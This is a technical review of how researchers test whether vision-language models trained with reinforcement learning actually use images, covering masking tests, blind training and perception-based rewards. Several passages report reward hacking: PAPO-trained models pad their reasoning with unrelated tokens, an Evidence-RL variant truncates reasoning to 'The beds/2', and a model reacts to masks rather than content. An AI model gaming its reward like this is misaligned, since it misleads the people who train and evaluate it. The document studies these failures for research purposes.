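When a question comes with several images, researchers can mask whole images. Cho, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *ASTERISM*, looked for benchmark questions that are supposed to combine several images but can be answered from one. Two language models with image input audited the questions from 19 benchmarks, and a person resolved their disagreements. Together with an automatic filter, the audit found that one image was enough for 21.2% of 32,688 questions and the text alone for another 3.0%.

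A model can be right to use only one image. If the first photograph shows an empty beach, the statement "Both photographs show a red bus" is false whatever the second shows. The question is then unsuitable for testing whether a model combines images.

Cho and colleagues then tested 23 open models on multiple-choice questions with two to six images. They turned the hidden images grey without changing their number, order or size. Accuracy with one visible image is an average over the choice of that image. The recovery ratio is

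$$\rho = \frac{A_{\text{one}} - A_{\text{text}}}{A_{\text{all}} - A_{\text{text}}}$$

where $A_{\text{text}}$ is the accuracy with every image hidden. If a model scores 40% with no images, 45% with one and 65% with all of them, one image recovers 5 of the 25 points and the ratio is 0.2.

| Hidden images replaced by | Removed questions | Retained questions |
|---|---|---|
| Grey | 0.78 | 0.18 |
| Images from other questions | 0.65 | 0.14 |

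These are medians over the 23 models. "Removed" questions are those the audit rejected because one image or the text was enough to answer them. Every model recovered more on them than on the retained questions, with either replacement. The second row makes it unlikely that the difference comes from how models react to grey squares.

Averaging makes the ratio harder to interpret. If exactly one of six images contains the whole answer, only one choice in six reveals it, and the ratio is about 0.17 even though a single image is enough. If there were only two images, it would be 0.5. So the 0.18 for retained questions doesn't prove that they require several images. Some of them ask the model to find the one page or picture that holds the answer, and Cho and colleagues keep these because the search is part of the task. The evidence that the other retained questions need several images comes mainly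 from the audit. Human reviewers agreed with the audit's verdicts 82.6% of the time, about as often as they agreed with each other.

A model may not use all the images that a question requires. Cho and colleagues took three models' wrong answers to retained questions, given with all images visible, and checked whether each matched an answer the same model gave from a single image. It did in 75 to 85% of cases, compared with 46 to 53% for a random wrong option. A model that favours one option regardless of the images would also produce matches. When the researchers excluded answers that matched the text-only one, the figures were 66 to 69% against 46 to 52%. The gap is smaller but still considerable, so the models do seem to settle on an answer based on one image.

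### Evidence about models, not gains

None of the studies described here masks the relevant region both before and after a round of training. They test only finished models, so they don't show how much of a score gain came from using the right part of the image.

*ASTERISM* comes closest. Cho and colleagues trained three models with their own reinforcement learning method and with five other methods. They report that their method's advantage over the others was larger when all images were visible than when only one was. This comparison of training methods under a mask suggests that the extra gain depends on having several images, but it doesn't show which part of any image mattered.

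Cohere Labs' *When AI Doctors "See" What Isn't There* compares models before and after RLVR on medical questions. Training with images gave the highest accuracy, 58.8%, and the lowest image sensitivity, 39.8%. This suggests that a gain in accuracy might come with a lower masking contrast, but image sensitivity and masking contrast are different quantities, so the contrast could rise or fall.

Training changes which questions a model gets right, so contrasts measured before and after training would come from different sets of questions. A separate contrast for the questions the model got right both times would show whether its use of the evidence had changed. Some training methods also require masked images, in which case a change in the contrast may only reflect the model's exposure to black rectangles.

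Like removing the whole image, masking exposes text priors, answer-option cues, leaked captions and answers memorised from the text. It can also expose image-side and joint shortcuts if the cue lies outside the masked region. For example, if a model is asked the colour of a mug and says "red" because of a nearby kettle, it will keep its answer when the mug is masked. But if the mug has a brand name on it and every mug of that brand is red, the mask hides both the name and the colour. A model that only read the name will then show the same difference between the original and masked images as one that saw the red.

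## Training without images and testing with them

The tests so far change the input to a finished model, so they can't show what the model learned from. Blind training instead removes the images during training. Researchers train the same starting model twice, with the same questions, reward and number of steps, but in one run they replace every image with a blank one. They then test both models with real images. In the triangle example, the blind run would pair the question about the long side with a grey rectangle and reward the model whenever it answered 5. If that model later did as well on real diagrams as the normally trained one, a gain of that size would not require training images.

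A blind-trained model can still use a diagram at test, even if its last hundred training steps contained no images, because it learned to process images before either run began.

### The blind-gain share

The blind-gain share compares the two gains, both measured with real images at test:

$$\text{blind-gain share} = \frac{A_{\text{blind-trained}} - A_{\text{before}}}{A_{\text{normally trained}} - A_{\text{before}}}$$

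If accuracy rises from 40% to 60% after normal training but only to 50% after blind training, the share is 10 ÷ 20, or 50%.

The symbol $\rho_{\text{blind}}$ has different meanings in different papers. Xiang and colleagues use it for the blind-gain share. Ye and colleagues use it for blind retention and call the blind-gain share the "recovery share". The two ratios can differ a lot for the same model. After grey-canvas training, Ye and colleagues' 3B model had a blind-gain share of 52% on geometry problems but a blind retention of about 35%, taking chance as zero.

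The share shows how large a gain the same recipe can produce without images. A share of 50% doesn't mean that half of the normal gain was ungrounded, because the two models may have learned different things. If normal training adds 10 points through better diagram reading and blind training adds 10 points through better algebra, the share is 100%, even though the normal gain came entirely from images. Comparing the two models question by question would show whether they improved on the same problems.

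### Three studies, one surprise

Three studies published between April and October 2026 ran this control with reinforcement learning. The table gives gains in percentage points. The shares in the Zhang and Xiang rows are calculated from the accuracies in those papers, which do not report the shares themselves.

| Study and model | Training images replaced by | Test | Normal gain | Blind gain | Blind-gain share |
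|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, 3B | Blank images | Average of four maths benchmarks | 5.0 | 2.5 | 50% |
| Zhang and colleagues, 7B | Blank images | Same | 2.6 | 2.3 | 86% |
| Zhang and colleagues, 7B | Random other images | Same | 2.6 | 3.3 | 127% |
| Xiang and colleagues, 4B | Black images | Physics, all in text | 8.4 | 11.0 | 131% |
| Xiang and colleagues, 4B | Black images | Physics, all in the image | 4.4 | 6.6 | 150% |
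| Ye and colleagues, 3B | Grey canvases | Geometry3K | 23.8 | 12.5 | 52% |
| Ye and colleagues, 7B | Grey canvases | Geometry3K | 24.8 | 19.3 | 78% |

Zhang's and Ye's groups both trained Qwen2.5-VL on Geometry3K. Xiang's group trained Qwen3-VL-4B on about 8,000 physics problems, keeping only those that GPT-5-mini had judged to need their images. Even so, the model trained without images ended up scoring higher than the one trained with them.

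Some of these shares rest on very small differences. For Zhang and colleagues' 7B model, with a share of 86%, blank-image training fell short of normal training by an average of 0.4 points. The share ranged from 50% to about 160% on individual benchmarks, and the paper reports one score per condition, without repeated seeds. Ye and colleagues' estimate for their 7B model also comes from a single run, but the gain from normal training was almost ten times larger than for Zhang and colleagues' model, and the 95% interval for the share is 64 to 92%. For their 3B model, Ye and colleagues ran three seeds, which gave shares of 55%, 54% and 48%.

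Training with random images is a different control, in which each problem is paired with a real diagram from another problem. At 7B, the average score was 54.23 after this training and 53.52 after training with the right images. The 0.7-point lead combines higher scores on two benchmarks with lower scores on the other two, so the safer conclusion is that the right diagrams had no clear advantage. Zhang and colleagues present the result as striking, but it doesn't show that wrong diagrams teach more than right ones.

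Zhang and colleagues also trained with the images kept but the problem conditions and the question removed from the text. This raised the average by 2.6 points for both model sizes, about half of the normal gain at 3B and all of it at 7B. They had expected this training to do better than the runs with blank or random images, since many geometry diagrams show the given lengths and mark the unknown one. It didn't, which they take as a sign that the training makes poor use of images.

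The pattern held when the training data changed. On MMR1-V0, a varied set of 7,000 visual maths problems, normal training produced larger gains, and the blind-gain share was 83% at 3B and 88% at 7B. On CLEVR, which asks about generated scenes of simple shapes, the share was 72% at 3B. It was 142% at 7B, but that ratio means little because the normal gain was only 1 point. Blind training on CLEVR at 3B still raised the average score on the maths benchmarks by 2.5 points, although guessing at questions about shapes the model can't see is unlikely to teach it geometry. The training more plausibly made its answers more readable or its reasoning longer.

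### A gap that grew with the score

Xiang and colleagues predicted more specifically that better visual grounding should help most on the versions of their SeePhys Pro problems that depend most on the image. The gap between text and image should therefore have shrunk, but it grew.

| Training | All text | All image | Gap | Image accuracy ÷ text accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.9% | 6.4% | 3.5 points | 0.65 |
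| With real images | 18.3% | 10.8% | 7.5 points | 0.59 |
| With black images | 20.9% | 13.0% | 7.9 points | 0.62 |

The last column, which is not in the paper, makes the result less dramatic. If both versions had improved in proportion, the gap would have grown to about 6.5 points with real images and 7.4 with black ones. Most of the widening is therefore what we would expect from a model that solves about twice as many problems, and isn't evidence that training made the model worse at using diagrams. But the ratio didn't rise in either run, so there is no sign that training with real images improved diagram reading more than physics.

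The benchmark also has two intermediate versions, one whose diagram shows only the structure of the system and one whose diagram adds the labels and values. The gap between these two versions gives a similar result, since the curves for the two kinds of training stayed close and crossed during the run.

Results on other benchmarks were more mixed. Blind training often came close to normal training on MathVerse and MMK12, a set of school maths problems, and sometimes beat it. Normal training was clearly ahead for Qwen3-VL-4B on two physics benchmarks, PhyX and OlympiadBench, so the images did seem to help there. These comparisons use each run's peak gain, taken from its highest-scoring checkpoint, which favours lucky checkpoints in both runs. If luck adds the same amount to two unequal gains, their ratio moves towards 100%, so the blind-gain shares on these benchmarks may be too high.

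### Needing the image without having learned from it

Ye and colleagues tested every trained 3B model with real images, with grey canvases and with no image. They also trained a version on captions written by a model that had not been given the question. The table shows each model's gain over the untrained model under the same test condition, averaged over three seeds.

| Trained with | Tested with real images | Tested with grey canvases | Tested with no image |
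|---|---|---|---|
| Real images | 23.8 | 1.9 | 3.6 |
| Captions | 17.1 | 2.4 | 3.7 |
| No images | 13.7 | 1.5 | 4.4 |
| Grey canvases | 12.5 | 1.4 | 3.2 |

The model trained on grey canvases gained 12.5 points when tested with real diagrams and 1.4 points when tested with grey canvases. Its image-dependent gain is therefore 12.5 − 1.4 = 11.1 points, or 89% of the total, compared with 92% for the model trained on real images. Blanking the test images correctly shows that both gains depend on the image to nearly the same degree, but it can't show that the first model received no diagrams during the training that produced its gain.

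Removing the test image therefore doesn't show whether a model's gain came from training on images. In the triangle example, a model that can already read 3 and 4 off the diagram can get better at working out the 5, and the improvement shows only when the diagram is there. Training without images could teach that step through problems whose text contains enough information to solve them, or just by making the model reason more carefully.

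Better formatting explains only part of the gain. On the 497 questions where the untrained model already gave a readable answer, training with grey canvases produced 51% of the normal gain, and training with no images produced 54%.

Zhang and colleagues got a different result with a 7B model. Their blank-trained model gained an average of 2.3 points with both real and blank test images, so none of its average gain depended on the test image. Their 3B model gained 2.5 points with real images and 1.6 with blank ones. The two studies used the same model family and training problems, so neither of these explains the disagreement.

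The test questions probably explain the difference between the two studies. Their results on Geometry3K are close. With blank images, Zhang and colleagues' blank-trained models improved from 7.6% to 10.4% at 3B and from 9.7% to 14.1% at 7B, while Ye and colleagues' grey-trained models improved from 9.0% to 10.4% and from 8.0% to 13.1%. But Zhang and colleagues' averages come from four other benchmarks, which include versions of MathVerse problems whose text contains most of the information. On those problems, better reasoning can raise the score without a diagram. Ye and colleagues' result on ViRL39K, a mixed collection of visual reasoning problems, is consistent with this. Their 3B model gained 14.9 points when trained and tested on it with grey canvases, compared with 20.4 when trained and tested with real images.

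A score gain from training without images can disappear or persist when researchers remove the test image, depending on how much the questions reveal about the answers. In either case, the model did not need training images to achieve the gain.

### Deleting what was left

If the training images are black, the model must be learning from something else in the training data. To find out what, Xiang and colleagues removed or changed other parts of that data, while still testing with real images.

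The first test was to delete increasing amounts of the question text. With 25% deleted, Qwen3-VL-4B's peak blind gain was about 26.6 points on MathVerse and 19.0 on MMK12. With all of it deleted, the gain was nearly zero on MathVerse and below one point on MMK12. The physics results were noisier, but complete deletion again left almost no gain on two benchmarks. So the text is necessary for blind learning, and the reward procedure alone does not produce the improvement.

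Xiang and colleagues conclude that the model relies on leftover language, problem style, answer priors and general practice at reasoning. The experiment supports this list as a whole but can't separate the items. Deleting the text removes any shortcuts in it along with the problem the model was meant to practise on, so a model that learned shortcuts and one that learned better physics would both stop improving.

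The researchers also deleted particular kinds of text: background, statements of relevant knowledge, formulas, numbers, answer options or the question itself. In maths, the answer options were a visible source of the gain, especially for Qwen3-VL-4B on MMK12 and MathVerse. A model might learn, for instance, that a length of −3 can be ruled out, or that one option is typically the result of a common mistake. In physics, no single kind of text accounted for the gain. Deleting numbers, options or formulas could reduce it, but some of it remained after most of the deletions.

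Another possible explanation is that all-black images affect training in some special way. To check this, the researchers varied the mask rate from 10% to 90%. Gains early in training were positive at every rate tested and did not rise or fall steadily with the rate. That makes this explanation less likely, though a modest trend would be hard to detect because the peak scores are noisy.

Scores kept rising after the format reward had reached 90%, with both blind and normal training. After that point, Qwen2.5-VL-7B gained 19.1 points on MMK12 with blind training and 21.2 with normal training. On MathVerse, it gained 3.9 points with blind training and 9.6 with normal training. Formatting therefore can't fully explain the gains from either kind of training. The real images seem to have mattered much more on MathVerse, where the later blind gain was about 40% of the normal one, than on MMK12,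 where it was about 90%.

A model can learn from problems without their images even when a filter such as GPT-5-mini's has classified each one as needing its image, because the filter checks problems one at a time. A single question about the current in a circuit may be impossible to answer without the diagram, but a model can still learn from thousands of such questions which laws tend to apply, what size the answers usually are and how the options are written. Xiang and colleagues drew their training and test problems from the same pool of sources, so patterns specific to particular textbooks could also carry over, although no test problem appeared in training.

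### Bad credit or better reasoning

Xiang and colleagues attribute blind gains to the credit assignment failure described at the start, in which the reward also strengthens lucky guesses. Zhang and colleagues put more weight on general reasoning. When a model invents a missing diagram and still reaches the right answer, some of its steps may be sound, and rewarding them could teach it to reason better. Better reasoning would then help it use images it could already read.

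These accounts overlap, since one describes the reward and the other describes what the model learned from it, but they make different predictions about a model's answers without the test image. A cue in the question wording should work just as well with a grey canvas as with the diagram. On Geometry3K, however, about nine tenths of the grey-trained 3B model's gain disappeared when a grey canvas replaced the diagram at test time. Some improvement in how the model uses the diagram's information explains that gain better than a text shortcut does.

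The physics results support the same conclusion. Blind training raised accuracy on the all-text version of SeePhys Pro from 9.9% to 20.9%. Those problems state everything in words, so the model should solve them from the text. Xiang and colleagues attribute most of the gain to better selection of physical laws, better algebra and calculation, and greater familiarity with common problem types. These are legitimate improvements, but they don't involve better vision.

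Zhang and colleagues also argue that if blank-image training mainly taught models to guess well without images, blank-trained models should beat normally trained ones when both are tested on blank images. The blank-trained model scored slightly lower at 3B (25.5% against 26.1%) and slightly higher at 7B (31.5% against 30.7%). These small differences give little support to the idea that blank-image training teaches a special guessing skill.

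*Magistral* (2025), a report on the French company Mistral's first reasoning model, provides a cleaner case. Mistral took a model that could already process images and applied reinforcement learning using only text problems in maths and programming. The report finds that this maintained or improved the model's multimodal understanding. The maths problems were complete as written, and Mistral had rewritten multiple-choice problems to remove the options, so the model didn't need to invent a missing diagram or learn which options looked wrong. Mistral did not run matched training with images, so we can't calculate a blind-gain share, but the result makes it more plausible that reasoning learned from text can help with images.

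*What MLLMs Learn about When they Learn about Multimodal Reasoning* seems to disagree. It separates performance into perception, reasoning and the ability to combine them, and finds that reinforcement learning chiefly improves perception. But testing perception at the end of training shows which skill improved, not whether the training images improved it. On the counterfactual pairs from Ye and colleagues, for example, grey-canvas training improved the 3B model's reading of marked points by 13.8 points, almost as much as normal training did. Such a test would show better perception in both cases, even though one of the models had trained on grey rectangles. The ability must have been largely present already, and training made it more reliable or its results easier to extract.

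Blind training can also do harm. In the same experiment, accuracy at finding a named point fell by 2.8 percentage points after grey-canvas training. Each of the three grey-trained runs lost between 45 and 51 pairs that the untrained model had solved, and 39 of these were the same in all three. Random losses would be expected to have almost no overlap. Within the lost pairs, all three runs got the same 40 individual images wrong, and they gave identical wrong answers on 39 of them. In 14 cases they answered 1 when the correct answer was −1. A dropped minus sign would explain those answers, but so would other errors.

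At least one model trained with real images made the same mistake on 29 of the 39. Ye and colleagues rightly infer that the training images didn't cause these errors. Training seems to have shifted the model's answering habits in the same direction with or without images.

The idea that visual training can help for non-visual reasons is older than RLVR. In *A Negative Case Analysis of Visual Grounding Methods for VQA*, Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020) examined methods that trained models to rely on image regions people had marked as important. These methods had produced impressive gains on a dataset designed to penalise text priors, but training with irrelevant or random regions produced similar gains. The researchers concluded that the extra training regularised the models, stopping them from fitting the text priors too closely. A year later, Wu and colleagues reached much the same conclusion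 about the use of photographs in translation.

### When grey images teach nothing

Blind gains can be avoided. Ye and colleagues used their plots of labelled points to design training problems that a model can't answer correctly without the image. Half of the 2,880 training questions asked for a coordinate of a point described by its position, such as the lowest one, and half asked which point fit such a description. The training plots had 8 or 12 points, and those in the main test had 20.

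Before training, the 7B model answered 42.5% of the coordinate questions on the 20-point plots correctly. After 30 steps of training, accuracy averaged 74.6% over four seeds with real images and 39.3% with grey canvases, slightly below the starting accuracy. Training with real images scored higher by 35.5, 34.5, 38.0 and 33.5 points in the four seeds. The average difference is 35.4 points, with a 95% interval over seeds from 32.3 to 38.4, so chance variation between seeds does not explain it.

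The gain also depends on having the image at test, since every model scored zero on the 20-point plots when the researchers replaced them with grey canvases. These results rule out both senses of "ungrounded" for nearly all of the gain. The skill also extended beyond the wording of the training questions. On the separate set of named-point pairs, real-image training raised pair accuracy by 14.5 points on average, while grey-canvas training raised it by less than half a point. The image encoder stayed frozen, so training improved how the model used visual information it already had.

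The reversal has a simple mechanical explanation. GRPO learns about correctness only from groups that contain both right and wrong answers. If each answer is right with probability $p$, a group of five contains both with probability

$$1 - p^5 - (1-p)^5$$

Zhang and colleagues' 7B model answered 9.7% of Geometry3K problems correctly with blank images. If that probability were the same for every problem, about 40% of groups would be mixed, which leaves plenty to learn from. If problems vary, 40% is an upper limit. On Ye and colleagues' plots, the untrained 7B model answered only 133 of 46,080 samples (0.3%) correctly without images. At that rate, about 1.5% of groups would be mixed. In the grey-canvas runs, 2 to 5% of the first groups of coordinate questions were mixed, and none of the groups for naming a point were. With real images, 58 to 67% of the coordinate groups and 88 to 89% of the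 naming groups were mixed.

This explanation also weakens the control. The real-image and grey-canvas runs used the same reward rule but received very different amounts of reward. After 30 steps, 97% to 99% of answers were correct in the real-image runs, against 2% to 5% in the grey-canvas runs. The grey-trained model may have failed to improve because it lacked images or because it received almost no reward. Its compliance with the answer format did rise from about 87% to 100%, so learning the format can't explain the advantage of real images. But general practice at answering such questions correctly may have contributed to that advantage.

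The caption experiment described at the start helps with this problem because the captioned runs kept the images and earned about as much reward as the ordinary runs. The captioned runs gained only 12.0 points, while the ordinary runs with the same three seeds gained 32.3, and the difference was at least 18.5 points for every seed. Rewarded practice on these questions, even with the plots shown, was not enough to produce the full gain.

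When the captioned models were also given captions at test, they reached 61.0 to 65.5%, below the 73.0 to 76.0% that the ordinary models achieved from the image alone, so a change in the form of the prompt doesn't explain the shortfall. The captions contained few of the answers on these crowded plots, which put a model that had learned to depend on captions at a disadvantage.

The source of the 12 points is harder to determine. They might come from general practice, but the model could still see the plots in the captioned runs. An untrained model could answer only 58% of the coordinate questions from the captions on 8-point plots and 45% on 12-point plots, so looking at the plots could still improve the model's reward during training. A model trained with captions and grey canvases would earn more reward than one trained with grey canvases alone, but it couldn't learn from the plots. Comparing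 that run with the captioned run would show how much of the 12 points came from images.

Ye and colleagues then mixed the plots with ordinary problems from ViRL39K. After 30 steps on ordinary problems alone, accuracy on coordinate questions about a separate set of 20-point plots fell by 1 percentage point. It rose by 27.5 points when a third of the training questions were about plots, and by 33.0 when all of them were. The one-third mixture kept accuracy on held-out ViRL39K problems at 51.9%, close to the untrained model's 50.9%, while training only on plots lowered it to 41.9%. Including a moderate share of problems that require looking at the image therefore seems better than training only on them, at least in this single set of runs.

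These results all come from plots. They show that the standard reward can teach a model to use images when the questions leave no other way to earn it. Photographs are a harder test because a designer can't control every clue in the text or background.

### What the grey rectangle also hides

Blind training can separate format gains and better general reasoning from visual gains, which the other tests can't do. A model can learn the format and improve its general reasoning without images, so these gains also appear in the blind run, and subtracting that run's gain from the gain with images removes them. The same applies to text priors, answer-option cues and test items memorised from their text, and to leaked captions if the blind run's prompts still contain them. The subtraction works only to the extent that both runs learn these things equally well, and the plots show that this assumption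 can fail badly when one run earns hardly any reward.

This test misses image-side and joint shortcuts. Suppose researchers train a model on the invented dog photographs. Trained with the real images, the model could learn the brightness rule and rise from 50% to 100%. Trained with grey canvases, it would stay at 50%. The blind-gain share would be zero, and the whole gain would come from the training images, even though the model had not learned to detect dogs.

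## Rewarding sensitivity to image changes

Developers can also build a perturbation test into training by rewarding a model when its output changes with the image. This is meant to fix the credit assignment problem described at the start. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an example in which a model earns a high reward for a correct answer about a chart while inventing the visual evidence for it.

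A model's confidence can drop under masking even if the model doesn't read the image. When a mask covers a red mug, a model that reads the mug's colour becomes less confident in "red", but so does a model that lowers its confidence whenever it detects a mask. Ordinary training does little to encourage the second behaviour. Rewarding the drop reinforces whatever produces it, and detecting black squares is much easier than reading the colour of a mug. A larger drop after such training is therefore weaker evidence of better vision than it would be after ordinary training.

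### A bonus for changing under a mask

Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Perception-Aware Policy Optimization for Multimodal Reasoning*, added a masking term to GRPO and called the result PAPO. For each answer $o$ to a question $q$ about an image $I$, the method computes the answer's probability twice, once with the image and once with a copy in which random black patches cover about 60% of it. The objective, in shortened form, is

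$$J_{\text{PAPO}} = J_{\text{GRPO}} + \gamma\, D_{\text{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(o \mid q, I)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(o \mid q, I_{\text{mask}})\big] - \eta_1 H[\pi_\theta] - \eta_2 H[\pi_\theta^{\text{mask}}]$$

$D_{\text{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and has no upper limit. Training rewards larger values. The $H$ terms penalise entropy, or uncertainty, with and without the mask, and some runs omit them. The weight $\gamma$ is small, usually 0.01 or 0.02.

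The paper estimates the divergence from the ratio $r$ of the two probabilities, as $r - \log r - 1$. If the model gives "red" a probability of 0.8 with the whole photograph and 0.2 with the masked one, $r$ is 4 and the estimate is 1.6. If the mask doesn't change the probability, the estimate is 0. If the mask raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.8, the estimate is still positive, at 0.64. The term doesn't depend on whether the answer is correct, so only the ordinary reward pushes the model towards correct answers.

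Wang and colleagues trained three small models on ViRL39K and report relative improvements of 4.4 to 17.5% over training without the term. The table gives average accuracy over their nine test sets, with differences in percentage points. DAPO is a variant of GRPO that skips questions whose sampled answers are all correct or all incorrect, and drops GRPO's penalty for drifting from the starting model.

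| Model and training method | Without the term | With the term | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, GRPO | 47.9% | 49.9% | 2.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B, GRPO | 46.8% | 49.3% | 2.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, GRPO | 58.8% | 61.7% | 2.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, GRPO without the drift penalty | 61.3% | 61.5% | 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, DAPO | 55.0% | 63.2% | 8.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, DAPO with an entropy penalty | 62.3% | 63.2% | 0.9 |

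The 17.5% figure comes from the DAPO comparison at 7B, where the baseline collapsed during training. An entropy penalty alone recovered most of the lost accuracy, so the rest of the method accounts for 0.9 points. The first two rows are the cleanest comparisons because no run in either row used the entropy penalty, and they support a gain of 2 or 2.5 points for small models.

The gains were larger on test sets that depend more on the image, as expected from the method. But in the 7B GRPO comparison, more than half of the average gain came from one object-counting set, where accuracy rose from 73.9% to 89.8%. One of the PAPO runs that later collapsed scored 92.5% on that set, so a high counting score doesn't show that training went well.

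Wang and colleagues also examined 200 errors by hand from a model trained with ordinary GRPO. They classed 67% as errors of perception, such as matching a length to the wrong side of a triangle, and PAPO reduced the number of perception errors by 30.5%. In a follow-up with 60 of these errors, PAPO answered 41% of the questions correctly and made a different kind of error on another 25%. One strength of this evidence is that it doesn't rely on masks. However, the follow-up includes only questions that the first model got wrong, and any second model would get some of them right by chance, so a second run of ordinary GRPO would provide a useful baseline.

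### Nonsense that scored well

The divergence has no upper limit, so a model can keep increasing it without answering any better, which Wang and colleagues describe as hacking the loss. A 7B model trained with $\gamma = 0.02$ and no entropy penalty began to fill its reasoning with unrelated words and numbers, and such unpredictable text is an easy way to make two distributions differ. A judge model rated its responses about 18% lower for relevance to the question than those of the GRPO model, and the divergence varied 8.4 times as much from token to token.

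Larger models, larger values of the weight $\gamma$ and completely black masks made collapse more likely or faster. Raising $\gamma$ from 0.02 to 0.04 cut the 3B model's average accuracy from 49.9% to 34.4%. Wang and colleagues suspect that a completely black image teaches the model to attend to an image regardless of its content. MiniCPM-V-4.5 behaved much the same way in the driving study.

Penalising entropy both with and without the mask prevented collapse at moderate weights. Collapse is the most visible problem because it produces nonsense. A model that writes fluent, relevant answers but merely reacts to black patches would be much harder to notice.

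### An audit of one region

*Evidence-RL* (2026) objects that PAPO rewards sensitivity to the image as a whole, and proposes a reward for depending on the relevant part. It calls the test behind the reward Counterfactual Evidence Disentanglement. For each sampled answer $y$, the method takes a region $\Omega$ that probably contains the evidence and replaces the image tokens there with the average of neighbouring tokens. The sensitivity is the fall in the answer's log-probability:

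$$s(\Omega) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid I, q) - \log \pi_\theta(y \mid I_{\setminus\Omega}, q)$$

The method repeats this for three other regions of the same size, the irrelevant-region control from the masking tests, and computes a margin from their mean and standard deviation:

$$m = \tanh\left(\frac{s(\Omega_{\text{evidence}}) - \text{mean}(s_{\text{other}})}{\text{std}(s_{\text{other}}) + \epsilon}\right)$$

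The reward is the correctness score multiplied by $g(m) = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 + \tanh(m/0.2))$, where $m$ is the margin, plus a small bonus of $0.1m$. Correctness therefore matters most, and the margin mainly ranks correct answers against each other. In one example, two responses correctly answered "4" to a question about wheels. The one that assumed a saloon car has two wheels at each end earned 0.11, while the one that described the wheels in the picture earned 0.78.

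The multiplier is close to an on-off switch. Suppose hiding the other regions lowers the log-probability by 0.5 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.2. If hiding the evidence lowers it by 0.6, the multiplier is 0.99. A drop of 0.5 gives a multiplier of 0.5, and a drop of 0.4 gives 0.01. Small differences can therefore determine nearly the whole reward, and the standard deviation is calculated from only three regions.

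The choice of region is also rough, because it relies on object boxes from COCO, a set of labelled photographs, and a box may not contain what the question asks about. On 500 counting questions, hiding the chosen box had a larger effect than hiding the other regions 63.4% of the time. With blank images, the figure fell to 40.4%, so the signal does come from image content. Replacing the chosen box with a random object's box cut the average margin from 0.268 to 0.015. These are good controls for the measurement used as a reward, but they don't show that training on it made a model use the right evidence.

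### Large gains over weak baselines

*Evidence-RL* reports that average accuracy on nine benchmarks rose for all four models it trained, by 4.6 points for Qwen2.5-VL-3B, 5.9 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, 1.3 for Qwen3-VL-8B and 11.3 for Qwen3.5-9B. It also compares training methods on Qwen3.5-9B, using the same data and number of steps. Average accuracy was 73.8% with the evidence reward, 61.2% with training for correctness alone and 41.1% with retrained PAPO.

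The 12.6-point difference between the evidence reward and correctness alone probably overstates what the audit adds. Correctness training left the model 1.2 points below its untrained average, and its MMMU score fell from 66.2% to 36.0%, which suggests that the run damaged something more general than vision. PAPO's low score also has little to do with vision, because 58% of its responses reached the 24,000-token limit, often by repeating themselves. In the paper's comparison on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the PAPO model averaged 63.8%, against 67.1% for the evidence reward.

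The gain over the untrained 9B model also needs careful interpretation. About a quarter of it comes from VLMsAreBlind, a benchmark of simple visual tasks, where accuracy rose from 46.4% to 73.1%. Correctness training reached 72.9% there, so the audit added only 0.2 points. The untrained model's score also matches the paper's score for Qwen2.5-VL-7B to two decimal places, which may be a copying error.

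The most relevant result is on FREAK, a benchmark of fine visual details that includes pictures that contradict common expectations, such as a rickshaw with three tyres. Qwen2.5-VL-7B improved from 12.2% to 26.4%. Qwen3.5-9B scored 23.1% with the evidence reward and 18.7% with correctness training, so some of the improvement seems to come from the audit.

A model can also game this method. In one version, the audit covered the whole reasoning text instead of the final answer, and averaged the margin over its tokens. The model responded by shortening its reasoning on counting questions to an average of 3.6 tokens, compared with 49.3 when the audit covered only the answer. When asked how many beds were in a picture, it wrote "The beds/2". This version earned more reward in training but gained slightly less on the benchmarks, 10.6 points compared with 11.3.

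### Choosing the data instead

A milder approach uses the perturbation to choose training data and leaves the objective alone. Lee and Hwang (2026), in *Focusing Where Vision Matters*, define the Visual Information Gain (VIG) of an example with question $Q$, image $I$ and known answer $A$ as

$$\text{VIG} = \log\frac{\text{PPL}(A \mid Q)}{\text{PPL}(A \mid Q, I)} = L(A \mid Q) - L(A \mid Q, I)$$

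Here $L$ is the model's average loss per token on the answer, and the perplexity PPL is $e^L$. The version without the image uses a heavily blurred copy instead. For an answer about a white cat beside its bowl, VIG was 0.92 with the matching photograph, 0.41 with a cat of another colour and −0.52 with a dog. A VIG of 0.92 means the answer's perplexity was about 2.5 times lower with the photograph than with the blurred copy.

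The method scores every example with an early version of the model and keeps the top 70%. It trains only on tokens in those examples whose own gain reaches the same threshold. With this method, LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open model from 2023, trained on 34% fewer tokens, and its accuracy on CV-Bench rose from 59.2% to 62.5%. The 13B version trained on 79% fewer tokens and improved from 60.2% to 62.9%.

An experiment with the 7B model separates the two kinds of selection. Higher is better in the first two results columns, and lower is better in the last two, which measure invented content.

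| Training data | LLaVA-Bench | MMBench | Captions with invented objects | Hallucinated answers on MMHal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 59.0 | 65.5 | 52.9% | 71.3% |
| Random 70% of examples | 56.9 | 56.0 | 54.9% | 74.5% |
| Top 70% of examples by VIG | 58.1 | 57.6 | 50.2% | 68.1% |
| Top 70%, selected tokens only | 61.2 | 66.3 | 49.1% | 61.8% |

Lee and Hwang write that selecting examples, without selecting tokens, outperformed training on the full dataset on all four measures, but their table shows lower scores on LLaVA-Bench and MMBench. Token selection accounts for most of the improvement, and its threshold for the 7B model was −0.021. Even "the", with a gain of about 0.03 in their data, passes that threshold, so the filter mainly removes words that the image made harder to predict. Training on the same number of randomly chosen tokens would show whether the visual score matters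 or whether removing tokens helps in itself.

Selection is harder to game than a reward because the scores come from a fixed model, so the model in training can't change them. But selection still repeats the test's mistakes. If a model can guess the answer "tennis" from a visible racket, the example gets a high score whether or not the question is about the racket.

### A model that learned to see masks

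Suppose a model answers "red" to a question about a mug's colour because it sees a red kettle nearby, and training with a term like PAPO's then teaches it to spread its probability over ten colours whenever it detects a mask. These invented numbers compare the probability it gives to "red" with the probability given by a model that reads the mug.

| Image | Before training | After training | Model that reads the mug |
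|---|---|---|---|
| Original photograph | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Random black patches over 60% | 80% | 10% | 40% |
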